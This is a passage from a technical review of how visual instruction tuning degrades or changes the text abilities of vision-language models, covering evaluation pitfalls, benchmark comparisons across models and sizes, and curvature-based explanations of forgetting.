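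### Prompts, examples and graders

Most studies use a public program that sends the test prompts to a model and grades the replies. Choi and colleagues ran one, lm-evaluation-harness, under two protocols. Their "instruct" protocol gives no worked examples and wraps each question in the model's chat template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Their "community-default" protocol omits the template and adds each task's usual number of worked examples, such as five for MMLU and eight for GSM8K. The gaps they published come from the instruct protocol, which is closer to how people use these models.

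Testing both models under one protocol removes some of the distortion, but a change in the protocol can still affect the two models differently. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, found this in text-only models. On GSM8K, the base version of Llama 3 70B beat the instruction-tuned version by 32.7 points without examples in the prompt, but by 3.9 points with eight examples. They counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was correct, and they generated those attempts differently for the two versions, so the exact gaps may not carry over to ordinary testing. Still, a retention ratio calculated from these scores would be very different with and without the examples.

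Copying the reference score from another publication is riskier still, because the test settings may not match. Choi and colleagues report that Molmo2-O, a VLM from the Allen Institute for AI, scores 19.7 points below the published GPQA-Diamond result for its reference, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. When they tested Olmo-3 themselves, the gap was 10.6 points, so nearly half of the apparent loss came from different test settings.

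The choice of grading program can also distort a retention figure. On MATH-500, Munjal and colleagues graded the same kinds of output with a standard rule-based grader and with Math-Verify, which is better at recognising equivalent mathematical expressions. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 points below its base version under the standard grader and 0.8 points below it under Math-Verify. These gaps would give retention ratios of 88% and 99%, respectively.

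Including worked examples in the prompt can help show whether a model has lost an ability or is only failing to answer in the expected format. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, studied text-only models before and after further training. They found that a model specialised in programming could answer a question about a US president and then continue into code, which made the answer hard to extract. Examples in the prompt reduced this problem. For the same reason, they gave base models a few examples solely to teach them the answer format.

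An unusually low score often indicates a problem with the test protocol. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, tested VLMs on questions given as text and as images of text. Mistral's Pixtral-12B solved 3.8% of GSM8K maths problems given as text. It solved 55.1% when it first transcribed each problem from an image and then received its own transcription as a text prompt. A transcription contains no more information than the original problem, so the 51-point difference probably comes from the prompt's layout or wording, or from how the grader read the replies. The 3.8% is therefore a poor measure of Pixtral's ability to do maths.

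Sun and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 19.5% on text-only GSM8K. This is hard to reconcile with the 14.3-point loss that Choi and colleagues measured for the same model. Its reference model scored 90.7 in one of their checks, so a loss of that size would leave the VLM at about 76.

### Extracting the language model

Test programs written for text-only models often can't load a VLM, so Choi and colleagues extracted the language model from each VLM and saved it as a text-only model. This mostly means renaming the weights so that the software can load them, but the copy must include every part that image training may have changed. They kept the VLM's own input embeddings and its output layer, which converts the final hidden state into a probability for each token. For Qwen3-VL, they also kept the scaling weights that the model applies to its queries and keys.

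If the software filled in any part of the extracted language model from the original LLM, the test would measure a hybrid of the two. To rule this out, Choi and colleagues gave the same text prompts to the extracted model and to the language model inside the VLM, and confirmed that the outputs matched. Any study that extracts a language model should include this check, which takes little effort.

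### Lucky guesses

On multiple-choice tests, lucky guesses hide part of the loss. The chance correction from the previous section, which Colasurdo and colleagues took from Harmon and colleagues, amounts to subtracting one lucky guess for every $k-1$ wrong answers, where $k$ is the number of options. Here is a made-up example with 100 four-option questions:

| | Reference LLM | VLM | VLM ÷ reference |
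|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 50 | 83% |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 50 | |
| Estimated lucky guesses (wrong answers ÷ 3) | 13.3 | 16.7 | |
| Estimated known answers | 46.7 | 33.3 | 71% |

The VLM can answer fewer questions without guessing, so it guesses more often and gets more answers right by chance. This is why the raw retention of 83% is higher than the corrected 71%.

The correction multiplies every difference in accuracy by $k/(k-1)$, which is 4/3 for four options and 2 for yes-or-no questions. It multiplies the random error by the same factor, so a loss looks bigger but is no more certain. Colasurdo and colleagues tested the base model on 1,425 MMLU questions, and the 95% interval for its estimated share of known answers runs from 28.8% to 35.7%. When they applied the correction to their 30 tuned models, none fell outside the base model's interval on any benchmark.

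Real models also don't guess evenly. A model that can rule out two of the four options will guess correctly half the time, and the formula will count some of those guesses as knowledge.

### Random variation

Small tests give imprecise ratios. Sun and colleagues report HumanEval separately from their main results because scores based on one attempt at each of 164 problems vary a lot. If two models both score about 50% and their errors are independent, the standard error of the retention ratio is about 11 percentage points. Two equally good models could easily produce a ratio anywhere from 78% to 122%. Without a paired comparison, a HumanEval retention of 90% is therefore weak evidence of a loss.

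Training also adds variation, because the order of the data and the initial values of any new weights are random. Colasurdo and colleagues note that their error estimates leave this out, and they trained most of their models only once. In the one exception, they tuned a model on medical text and then on an image style, and repeated the second stage with a different random start. MMLU accuracy was 44.0% the first time and 44.9% the second, a difference well within the sampling error.

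A retention figure can depend heavily on when training stops. In the image-tuning run on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the IFEval score was 34.2 (57% retention) after 3,000 steps, 40.5 (68%) after 4,000 and 43.6 (73%) after 10,000. Over the same period, the text-only run stayed between 53.1 and 56.9. If a paper tests only one checkpoint per method, one method could therefore appear better at preserving language abilities just because its training stopped at a favorable point.

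### Losses hidden by gains

A retention ratio compares totals, so prompts that a model newly passes can offset prompts that it no longer passes. Choi and colleagues compared results on each of IFEval's 541 prompts. The reference model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, passed 390 and Qwen2.5-VL passed 338, for a retention ratio of 87%. But 39 of those 338 were prompts that the reference had failed. Qwen2.5-VL passed only 299 of the 390 prompts that the reference passed, or 77%.

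The last two columns below are calculated from their counts.

| VLM | Both pass | Lost | Gained | Both fail | Retention ratio | Reference's passes kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 407 | 43 | 33 | 58 | 98% | 90% |
| Qwen3-VL | 394 | 56 | 27 | 64 | 94% | 88% |
| InternVL3 | 294 | 96 | 48 | 103 | 88% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 299 | 91 | 39 | 112 | 87% | 77% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 195 | 83 | 40 | 223 | 85% | 70% |
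| Molmo2-O | 317 | 126 | 25 | 73 | 77% | 72% |

The counts also help show whether an overall loss is real. If image training had no overall effect, each changed result would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. For InternVL3.5, 76 results changed, and losses outnumbered gains by 10. The standard error of that difference is $\sqrt{76}$, or about 9, so chance could easily explain it. Qwen2.5-VL lost 52 more prompts than it gained, with a standard error of about 11, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

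Some prompts would change even without a real change in ability. On a multiple-choice test, Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of questions that go from right to wrong through guessing alone as

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{(1-a_{\text{before}})(1-a_{\text{after}})}{k-1}$$

In the made-up example above, this is $0.4 \times 0.5 / 3$, or about 7 questions in 100, and the same number would go from wrong to right. The formula assumes that the guesses before and after training are independent. A VLM probably repeats many of its starting LLM's guesses, so the true number is likely to be lower. Luck also affects IFEval scores, even though IFEval has no options to guess among. For example, a reply of 402 words passes a 400-word minimum, but a slightly different reply might not.

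How much the hidden losses matter depends on the test. Harmon and colleagues argue that remembering one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another, so for factual knowledge the share of old successes kept is the more useful number. The argument is weaker for IFEval, where many prompts test the same skill. A user who wants replies of the right length cares about the overall pass rate, which the retention ratio captures well. A company that has tested a fixed set of prompts on the original model has more reason to care about the 77%.

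### Why different kinds of score disagree

Researchers measure text ability in three main ways:

- **Likelihood scoring** compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed answers and takes the highest as its choice. The model doesn't write anything.
- **Perplexity** measures how well the model predicts an existing text of $N$ tokens. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 14 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 14 tokens.
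- **Free generation** lets the model write a reply, which a program or a person then grades.

The formula for perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Colasurdo and colleagues found an extreme disagreement between retention measures when they tuned a model on Welsh text and then on an image style. The image stage raised the model's perplexity on English Wikipedia text from 12 to 230. When they asked the model to continue an English sentence, it produced only blank space. Yet its MMLU accuracy, measured by likelihood scoring, fell only from 47.7% to 47.2%.

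Likelihood scoring can hide damage to free generation because it compares only the probabilities of the listed answers. At the start of its continuation, the damaged model gave 84% of the probability to a line break. This ruins free generation, because the model writes the line break. But if the probabilities of A, B, C and D all shrink a hundredfold, their order stays the same and the grader records the same answer. Likelihood scores fall when the damage changes that order. After training on medical text and then on the image style, MMLU accuracy fell from 48.1% to 44.0%.

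Perplexity can also wrongly suggest either a loss or an improvement in language ability. In another experiment, Colasurdo and colleagues mixed a very small set of texts into image training. Perplexity rose from 14 to 55, while MMLU accuracy stayed within its margin of error. Tuning on Welsh alone lowered perplexity on English from 13.7 to 12.2, more likely because the Welsh training text and the English test text both came from Wikipedia and share its style than because the model's English improved.

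A model's writing can change even when its perplexity stays stable. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts each token from the correct text before it, but a model writing freely continues from its own earlier tokens, so one unusual choice can change everything that follows. Perplexity also averages over all tokens, whereas a single comma can make a response fail an IFEval prompt that forbids commas. Colasurdo and colleagues' medical model had almost the same perplexity and MMLU accuracy as the base model, but its freely generated English scored only 0.21 on a measure of similarity to the base model's writing. Their image-tuned models scored above 0.9 on the same measure.

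Choi and colleagues found that scores on MMLU and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, held up better than scores on format-sensitive tasks. The grading method could explain part of this contrast, because they graded MMLU and BoolQ by likelihood and the format-sensitive tasks by free generation. They reply that scores on GPQA-Diamond, which is also multiple-choice, still fell by 7.1 to 9.8 points in three of the VLMs. This doesn't settle the question, because GPQA-Diamond also involves free generation in their setup. The model writes out its reasoning, and a program extracts the chosen letter. MBPP is better evidence for their view, because it requires the model to write a whole program, and two of the same three VLMs scored 14 and 21 points higher on it than their reference. Free generation alone therefore doesn't explain the losses, though grading the same MMLU questions by both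 methods would show how much it contributes.

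## Which language abilities decline and by how much

When a language model becomes a VLM, its ability to follow precise instructions and solve multi-step maths problems declines most consistently. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests usually change by only a few points. Coding scores fall in some models and rise in others, and a few common-sense tests show clear gains. The loss depends so much on the starting LLM and the training recipe that no single percentage describes it.

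### Early findings

The most quoted figure comes from *PaLM-E* (2023), which describes a Google model for controlling robots that combines an image encoder with the PaLM language model. Its developers trained three sizes of the model, mainly on ordinary images and text, with robot data making up 8.9% of the mixture. They then compared them with the original PaLM models on 21 tests of language understanding and generation. On the generation tests, the smallest PaLM-E, with 12 billion parameters, lost 87.3% of the original model's score, while the largest, with 562 billion, lost 3.9%.

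The 87.3% figure covers only the generation tests. Srivastava and colleagues describe it correctly in one passage but apply it to all 21 tests in another.

Their own survey found much smaller changes. They applied the LLaVA-1.5 recipe to nine language models with 160 million to 7 billion weights, and tested each model before and after on five text tests. The harmonic mean of the scores fell for five models and rose for four. Generation again fared worse than understanding. On average, the nine models gained 0.15 points on the four understanding tests but lost 5.3 on Lambada, the only generation test.

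Lambada requires only one word per passage, so it is a narrow measure of generation. For the smallest model, Pythia-160M, Srivastava and colleagues added two tests in which the model writes short factual answers. The model lost between about 40% and 64% of its original score on each of the three generation tests.

Ratzlaff, Luo and colleagues (2024) showed how much the starting LLM matters in *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning*. They compared two versions of LLaVA-1.6 that differ only in the language model, one using Vicuna-7B and the other using Mistral-7B, a stronger model. The changes below are in points, calculated from their scores.

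| Test | Vicuna | Change in LLaVA | Mistral | Change in LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 20.1 | −3.3 | 39.5 | −6.7 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 56.5 | −0.5 | 66.0 | −6.3 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.0 | +1.8 | 35.6 | −4.2 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 75.5 | +1.4 | 81.3 | −3.1 |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 70.0 | +0.4 | 73.7 | −2.5 |
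| RACE-High (reading comprehension) | 41.6 | +1.6 | 46.1 | −1.5 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 48.6 | +3.3 | 59.0 | −1.2 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 59.9 | +9.8 | 66.8 | +5.3 |

Mistral's scores fell on seven of the eight tests, while Vicuna's rose on six. LLaVA-1.5, which also uses Vicuna but has different image data, had results similar to those of the Vicuna version of LLaVA-1.6. Ratzlaff and colleagues conclude that the choice of language model matters more than the image data, and suggest that stronger language models may lose more language ability.

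Two language models are too few to establish that second point, but the same image training did reduce Mistral's lead over Vicuna in average score from 7.9 points to 3.5. Although Mistral forgot more, its VLM still scored higher than Vicuna's on every test except OpenBookQA.

Maths scores on GSM8K also fell by almost the same proportion for both LLMs, by 17% in the Mistral version and 16% in the Vicuna version. They fell by 17% in LLaVA-1.5.

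### Two recent sets of measurements

Most of these early models are several generations old. The best current evidence comes from two studies, published in August and September 2026, that measure different things.

Choi and colleagues compared released VLMs with text-only reference models. This table shows the difference in points for six VLMs with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Test | InternVL3.5 | Qwen3-VL | LLaVA-OneVision | InternVL3 | Qwen2.5-VL | Molmo2-O |
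|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | −1.8 | −5.4 | −7.9 | −8.9 | −9.6 | −18.7 |
| GSM8K | −1.5 | −2.1 | −11.9 | −12.5 | −14.3 | −42.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | −0.6 | −1.9 | −8.4 | −7.1 | −9.8 | −10.6 |
| EQ-Bench | −0.8 | −2.4 | −8.6 | −10.3 | −11.2 | −64.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | +0.6 | −3.4 | −3.2 | −0.2 | −7.4 | |
| MBPP | −2.4 | +7.6 | −4.4 | +21.4 | +14.2 | |
| RULER | −0.4 | −0.2 | −6.0 | +0.6 | +0.3 | |
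| MMLU | +3.0 | +1.6 | −2.3 | +3.0 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| BoolQ | +7.6 | +6.0 | +0.1 | +4.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 |

(In EQ-Bench, the model rates how strongly the characters in a dialogue feel certain emotions. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and RULER tests the retrieval of information from long texts. Choi and colleagues give no Molmo2-O results for three of the tests, and its GPQA-Diamond figure here is the one with matched test settings.)

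These figures describe models that people use, but they include the effects of any extra text training the developers added. Jin and colleagues isolate the effect of image training better by giving six language models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, the same standard tuning on LLaVA-NeXT-780K, a public set of image instructions. The next table shows the results averaged over the six models.

| Test | Average score before | Average loss (points) | Smallest and largest loss | Loss as a share of the original score |
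|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 15.4 | 4.7 | 0.0 to 9.1 | 30% |
| MATH-500 | 40.4 | 10.6 | 0.2 to 17.8 | 26% |
| BBH | 46.2 | 9.1 | 3.8 to 12.8 | 20% |
| LogiQA2 | 37.3 | 4.5 | 1.6 to 6.5 | 12% |
| MBPP | 53.6 | 4.8 | 1.2 to 7.8 | 9% |
| GSM8K | 74.1 | 5.1 | 0.5 to 10.6 | 7% |
| GPQA | 33.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 to 3.6 | 6% |
| CoQA | 73.0 | 4.0 | 0.2 to 13.2 | 6% |
| SocialIQA | 49.3 | 2.1 | 0.1 to 3.5 | 4% |
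| ARC-Challenge | 53.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 to 2.6 | 1% |

The table leaves out bAbI, on which five of the six original models scored below 3. Across the other ten tests, vanilla tuning lowered 58 of the six models' 60 scores and left two unchanged. Much of the gains in released models therefore probably comes from other parts of their training.

### Instruction following

All six VLMs in the first table scored below their references on IFEval. Choi and colleagues extended this comparison to 17 VLMs, and 16 of them scored lower. The median loss was 7.9 points. Hugging Face's Idefics3-8B, which uses Llama 3.1, lost the most, at 22.7 points. Only Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B gained, by 1.7 points, or about nine of the 541 prompts.

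Choi and colleagues also sorted the failures by type of instruction, counting only prompts that the reference model passed and the VLM failed. One VLM cut short an essay that had to be 1,200 words long. In another case, the reply had to include "My answer is maybe", and the VLM wrote only "My answer".

The most common failures differ between models. Of the 91 prompts that Qwen2.5-VL newly failed, 28 involved punctuation, mostly a ban on commas. InternVL3, which has the same reference model, newly failed 21 punctuation prompts. Molmo2-O newly failed only three punctuation prompts but 30 that required a particular layout, such as a set number of sections or bullet points. Layout failures were also the most common for LLaVA-OneVision. Qwen3-VL's most common failures were on prompts that combine two demands, such as repeating the question before answering it.

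A developer who needs one kind of output should therefore test that kind directly. InternVL3 and LLaVA-OneVision differ by only one point in their overall IFEval loss, but a program that depends on bullet points or section headings would probably have more trouble with LLaVA-OneVision.

EQ-Bench scores also depend on format, because the grader has to find the ratings in a block of scores. Molmo2-O lost 64.6 points, a drop so large that many of its replies probably contained no block the grader could read. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the model stopped understanding emotions.

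Image training can also weaken the safety training that teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests, which none of these tests measures.

### Maths

GSM8K scores fell in all six of the VLMs in Choi and colleagues' main comparison, all three of the LLaVA models that Ratzlaff and colleagues tested, and all six of Jin and colleagues' models. The exceptions are two small Qwen3-VL models in Choi and colleagues' wider comparison. The 4-billion-weight version scored 13.9 points above its reference, and the 2-billion-weight version, described earlier, gained even more. Both gains are hard to attribute to image training.

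Scores fall more on competition maths than on grade-school maths. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, models lost an average of 10.6 points on MATH-500 and 5.1 on GSM8K. The contrast was greatest in Qwen2.5-14B, which lost only 0.5 points on GSM8K but 17.8 on MATH-500, or 41% of its original score. Someone who tested this model only on GSM8K would have concluded that its maths was intact.

Longer solutions give a model more chances to make a mistake, which would explain why the loss is larger on the harder test. Format could also contribute, because changing only the grader shifted a MATH-500 gap by ten points in Munjal and colleagues' comparison.

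The pattern does not hold for every model. Llama 3.1 8B lost 10.6 points on GSM8K and 8.0 on MATH-500, and Phi-4-Mini, a small Microsoft model, lost 9.7 and 7.2. Qwen3-0.6B lost almost nothing on MATH-500, but it had solved only 14% of the problems to begin with.

### Coding

Coding results are the least consistent. MBPP scores fell by 1.2 to 7.8 points in all six of Jin and colleagues' models. Among the released VLMs, two scored lower than their references and three scored higher, InternVL3 by 21.4 points.

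Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct appears in both studies, which helps explain the difference. It is the reference for the two VLMs with the largest gains, InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL. When Jin and colleagues tuned the same language model on images alone, its MBPP score fell from 47.6 to 40.2, so image training itself is unlikely to have caused the gains. The developers may have included code in the training data, or Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may have scored poorly under Choi and colleagues' test settings, which would inflate both VLMs' gains.

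Output format also affects code scores. Xia and colleagues' unprotected Mixtral VLM lost most of its MBPP score but improved on HumanEval. A general loss of programming ability would have lowered both scores. Both benchmarks consist of short, self-contained functions, so these results don't show how image training affects work on a large program.

### Factual knowledge and reading

Scores on knowledge tests decline much less. On MMLU, changes for the six released VLMs in the table ranged from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 3.0. Ratzlaff and colleagues found changes of similar size. ARC-Challenge scores barely changed in five of Jin and colleagues' six models, while the sixth, Qwen2.5-7B, lost 2.6 points.

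Losses are larger on harder knowledge tests. Qwen2.5-VL lost 2.1 points on MMLU but 7.4 on MMLU-Pro. Three of the VLMs lost between 7 and 10 points on GPQA-Diamond. These tests require more reasoning than MMLU, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean the model has forgotten facts.

The losses on GPQA in Jin and colleagues' results also look small partly because of guessing. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing alone would score about 25, and only 8.7 points of the six models' average of 33.7 before image training were above chance. The average loss of 2.0 points is 6% of the full score but 23% of the part above chance. The same correction raises the loss from 12% to 36% on LogiQA2, but only from 1% to 2% on ARC-Challenge. The claim that knowledge survives image training is therefore well supported for school science and the general knowledge in MMLU, but less so for graduate-level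 science.

Changes in reading comprehension scores depend on how the model has to answer. Four of the six released VLMs improved on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, and none lost more than 1.5 points. On CoQA and DROP, where the model writes its own answers, Jin and colleagues found average losses of 4.0 and 4.7 points, respectively. Phi-4-Mini lost 13.2 points on CoQA.

The DROP losses are hard to interpret. The original models scored 12 to 21 on it, which is low for models that scored 58 to 79 on CoQA. If the grader rejected many correct answers because of their wording, a change in writing style after image training would look like a loss of comprehension.

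The ability to find information in long texts changed little in most of the released VLMs that Choi and colleagues tested. On RULER, four of the five stayed within 0.6 points of their references, while LLaVA-OneVision lost 6.0 points.

### Common sense and spatial reasoning

The clearest gains are on CommonsenseQA, where all three LLaVA models that Ratzlaff and colleagues tested beat their starting LLMs, by 5 to 10 points. One possible reason is that pictures show everyday facts that people rarely write down. To examine this, they took 60 questions that a VLM answered correctly and its starting LLM did not. They judged that a picture could convey the knowledge needed for 60% of these questions, such as where cars usually travel at very high speeds. The other 40% were mostly abstract, such as what leads a person to commit murder.

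This only weakly supports the explanation, because they did not classify a comparison set of questions. If a picture could also help with 60% of all CommonsenseQA questions, the VLMs' gains would have no special connection to visual knowledge. Practice with the test format could also have helped. Srivastava and colleagues' breakdown of the LLaVA-1.5 data lists 66,000 examples from A-OKVQA, a set of image questions that require world knowledge and are presented here with multiple-choice options. Those examples could improve a model's handling of multiple-choice questions as well as its common sense.

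Other common-sense tests do not show the same gain. SocialIQA scores fell in all six of Jin and colleagues' models, though by no more than 3.5 points. The Mistral version of LLaVA lost 6.3 points on HellaSwag while gaining 5.3 on CommonsenseQA. Llama 2 gained 7.3 points on WSC273 after LLaVA training, but plain Pythia-1.4B lost 3.3 on the same test.

A study from November 2026 suggests that image training can change how a model reasons about space, even when the task is entirely in words. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, tested ten multimodal models from six families. For each, they calculated the average internal vector for text and the average for images, and took the difference as a direction $v$ of length one. They then removed this direction from the model's hidden states $h$ while it worked on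 text-only tasks:

$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha\,(h \cdot v)\,v$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this removes the whole component of $h$ along $v$. A model that does not use this direction should perform about as well without it.

In Chameleon-7B, a Meta model that represents text and images as tokens in one shared vocabulary, removing the direction at a single layer lowered accuracy on BBH's navigation task by 27.6 points. In that task, the model must determine whether a walker following written instructions ends up back at the start. Accuracy on true-or-false logic expressions rose by 5.6 points, so the change did not damage reasoning in general. As a control, Zhang and colleagues tried removing 101 random directions instead, and none had a comparable effect.

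Removing Chameleon's direction from LLaMA-7B, a text-only model with a matching architecture, lowered LLaMA-7B's navigation accuracy by only 2.0 points. This suggests that the dependence arose during Chameleon's training on images. The text-only Qwen models, however, already had a similar dependence, and image training strengthened it.

The results are less uniform than the Chameleon example suggests. In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the direction barely affected the navigation task but did affect a task about the colours and positions of objects. The experiment measures what a model relies on, not whether image training improved it. Overall BBH scores fell in all six of Jin and colleagues' models, so a change in how a model represents space can occur alongside a lower overall reasoning score.

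### Whether model size predicts the loss

*PaLM-E*'s results led to the view that larger models forget less. Later evidence supports this view within some model families, but not as a general rule. Srivastava and colleagues also cite a study of text-only language models in which smaller models forgot less.

Jin and colleagues provide the best test because they used the same recipe for every model. The table shows the average score across their 11 text tests.

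| Starting LLM | Weights (billions) | Before | After vanilla tuning | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 | 29.3 | 26.7 | 8.9% |
| Phi-4-Mini | 3.8 | 45.7 | 39.9 | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 49.0 | 43.9 | 10.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 44.9 | 39.7 | 11.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 44.0 | 39.7 | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 | 48.8 | 44.5 | 8.8% |

The smallest and largest models lost almost the same share of their scores. The results also don't fit well with Ratzlaff and colleagues' suggestion that stronger models lose more. The weakest model lost the fewest points, but it also started with the lowest score, and the percentage losses follow no clear order.

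The Pythia models do not show a steady trend either. On Lambada, they lost 12.0 points at 160 million weights, 8.6 at 410 million and 5.0 at 1 billion, but 8.1 at 1.4 billion and 9.2 at 2.8 billion. Forgetting on this test decreased with size only up to 1 billion weights, although Srivastava and colleagues conclude that larger models typically forget less.

In some released model families, larger models lose less, as expected. InternVL3's IFEval score fell by 12.2 points at 2 billion parameters, 8.9 at 8 billion and 5.2 at 14 billion. Ovis2's fell by 17.9 points at 8 billion and 6.7 at 34 billion. But Qwen3-VL lost about five points at each of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

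The training recipe can matter as much as size. Choi and colleagues compared three VLMs of similar size with the same reference model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. InternVL3 lost 8.9 points on IFEval, Qwen2.5-VL lost 9.6 and Ovis2 lost 17.9. The choice of language model also seems to matter, since the three VLMs whose reference was the newer Qwen3-8B lost between 1.8 and 5.4 points. Qwen3-8B differs from the older model in both architecture and training, so their effects can't be separated here.

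None of these later studies includes a model close to the size of the largest PaLM-E, so forgetting may be much smaller at hundreds of billions of weights. At the sizes most developers tune themselves, the number of weights is a poor predictor of how much language ability a model loses.

### Whether prior instruction tuning helps

Srivastava and colleagues conclude that language models that have already been instruction-tuned are more robust to forgetting. They tested two pairs of models, each made up of a plain version and an instruction-tuned one. Their scores are harmonic means over the five text tests.

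| Starting LLM | Instruction-tuned | Before LLaVA training | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | No | 47.7 | 45.5 | −2.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Yes | 40.2 | 41.4 | +1.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | No | 64.4 | 66.2 | +1.8 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | Yes | 64.1 | 64.4 | +0.4 |

Only the Pythia pair supports their conclusion, because plain Llama 2 gained more than Vicuna, its instruction-tuned version. The tuned Pythia also started 7.5 points behind the plain one, largely because it scored 15 points lower on Lambada. Its earlier tuning may already have caused much of the loss that image training caused in the plain model. After LLaVA training, the plain version had the higher text score in both pairs.

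Models that have already been instruction-tuned are more likely to lose instruction-following ability, because untuned models have little of it to lose. Xia and colleagues' untuned Mixtral gained on IFEval, whereas 16 of the 17 VLMs in Choi and colleagues' comparison scored below reference models that could already follow instructions. A developer who starts from an untuned model may therefore see a gain on IFEval but still end up with a VLM that follows instructions less well than one built from a tuned model.

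## How training on images damages text skills

Visual instruction tuning changes the weights that process every text prompt, but its loss (the error that training reduces) depends almost entirely on answers about images. This is enough to explain why text skills can decline, but not why some models lose far more than others or why instruction following suffers more than general knowledge. Researchers have offered more specific explanations, involving either the tokens a model favours in its output or the way it distributes attention, but none has strong causal evidence yet for text-only tasks.

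### What the training objective leaves out

Almost nothing in the loss penalises changes that harm text skills. Image training still protects some of these skills indirectly, because the training answers are in ordinary language and a change that made the model's English ungrammatical would also raise the loss on images. The skills most at risk are probably those that answers about images rarely require, such as writing a program or keeping to an exact word count.

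A standard approximation shows what determines the damage. Let $L(\theta)$ be the model's average loss on text when its weights are $\theta$, let $\theta_0$ be the weights before image training, and let $\Delta$ be the change that training makes. Then

$$L(\theta_0 + \Delta) - L(\theta_0) = g^\top \Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H \Delta + O(\|\Delta\|^3)$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, or slope, of the text loss at $\theta_0$. The Hessian matrix $H$ describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. *Towards guarantees for parameter isolation in continual learning* (2023) starts from the same expansion to analyse forgetting over a series of tasks.

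For a well-trained model, the slope is close to zero, so the curvature term accounts for most of the forgetting after a small update, as *PLATE* (2026) points out. That term has an upper limit:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H \Delta \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}\,\|\Delta\|^2$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the curvature in the steepest direction. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) used this reasoning to argue that forgetting depends on how sharply the old task's loss curves and how far the weights move. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) applied the same bound to models fine-tuned on one task after another.

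The direction of a change to the weights can matter as much as its size. Suppose a model had only two weights, and the text loss had a curvature of 100 along the first and 1 along the second. Moving the first weight by 0.1 would raise the text loss by 0.5, while moving the second by 0.1 would raise it by only 0.005.

The approximation holds only for small updates, as *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) notes, and image training may move a VLM's weights too far for it to apply. An instruction-tuned LLM is also unlikely to be at the minimum of the loss for every text task. Where the slope isn't zero, image training can happen to lower the loss, which is one way a VLM could improve on a test such as CommonsenseQA. Benchmark scores also differ from losses, because a tiny change in probabilities can add a single comma that makes a reply fail.

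### A random change of the same size

Choi and colleagues tested whether the size of the weight changes alone could explain the damage. They measured how far each attention and feed-forward matrix in Qwen2.5-VL-7B was from its counterpart in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, relative to the size of the original matrix. They then added random noise of the same relative size to the text-only model.

The noise lowered the IFEval score from 72.1 to 10.7. This 61.4-point loss is about six times the gap between the text-only model and Qwen2.5-VL. Weight changes of equal size therefore did very different amounts of damage, so the distance between weights can't predict forgetting by itself.

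The result also shows that image training damages text ability much less than a random change does. Random noise moves the weights in all directions, including those in which the text loss curves sharply. Training on fluent answers, along with any text data the developers included, would tend to avoid the directions that damage language most. But the noisy model had lost so much ability that the small-change approximation probably no longer applied, so the factor of six is not an estimate of relative curvature.

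### Image training compared with more text training

Further training of any kind might cause the same losses. Choi and colleagues first checked this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, the long-document model described earlier, which had extra training on text alone. It lost much less than Qwen2.5-VL on the format-sensitive tests. On EQ-Bench, for example, it lost 2.2 points, while Qwen2.5-VL lost 11.2.

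However, the two models' weights differed from their reference by unequal amounts. Choi and colleagues measured the operator norm of each weight change, which is the most it can stretch any input vector. In the later layers, the typical change in Qwen2.5-VL was 4.4 times as large as in the long-document model for the query matrices and 3.7 times as large for the key matrices. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of images from the effect of a larger update.

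Their experiment on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct is better controlled. It compares two runs with the same batch size, learning rate and number of steps, one trained on images and the LLaVA-1.5 instruction data and the other on Tülu, a set of text instructions. After just 1,000 steps, the IFEval score had fallen from 59.9 to 36.8 in the image run and to 53.1 in the text run. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, the image run regained 6.8 points on IFEval, and its accuracy on SEEDBench, a test of image understanding, rose from 60.1 to 64.8.

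This is good evidence that the image recipe does more harm than an ordinary text recipe, but weaker evidence that the images cause the harm, because the two datasets also differ in the kinds of answers they require. Nearly half of the LLaVA-1.5 examples require very short answers, and a model could learn to give short replies from them even without the images. A cleaner control would keep the questions and answers but replace each image with a written description.

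### Forgetting as a shift in output

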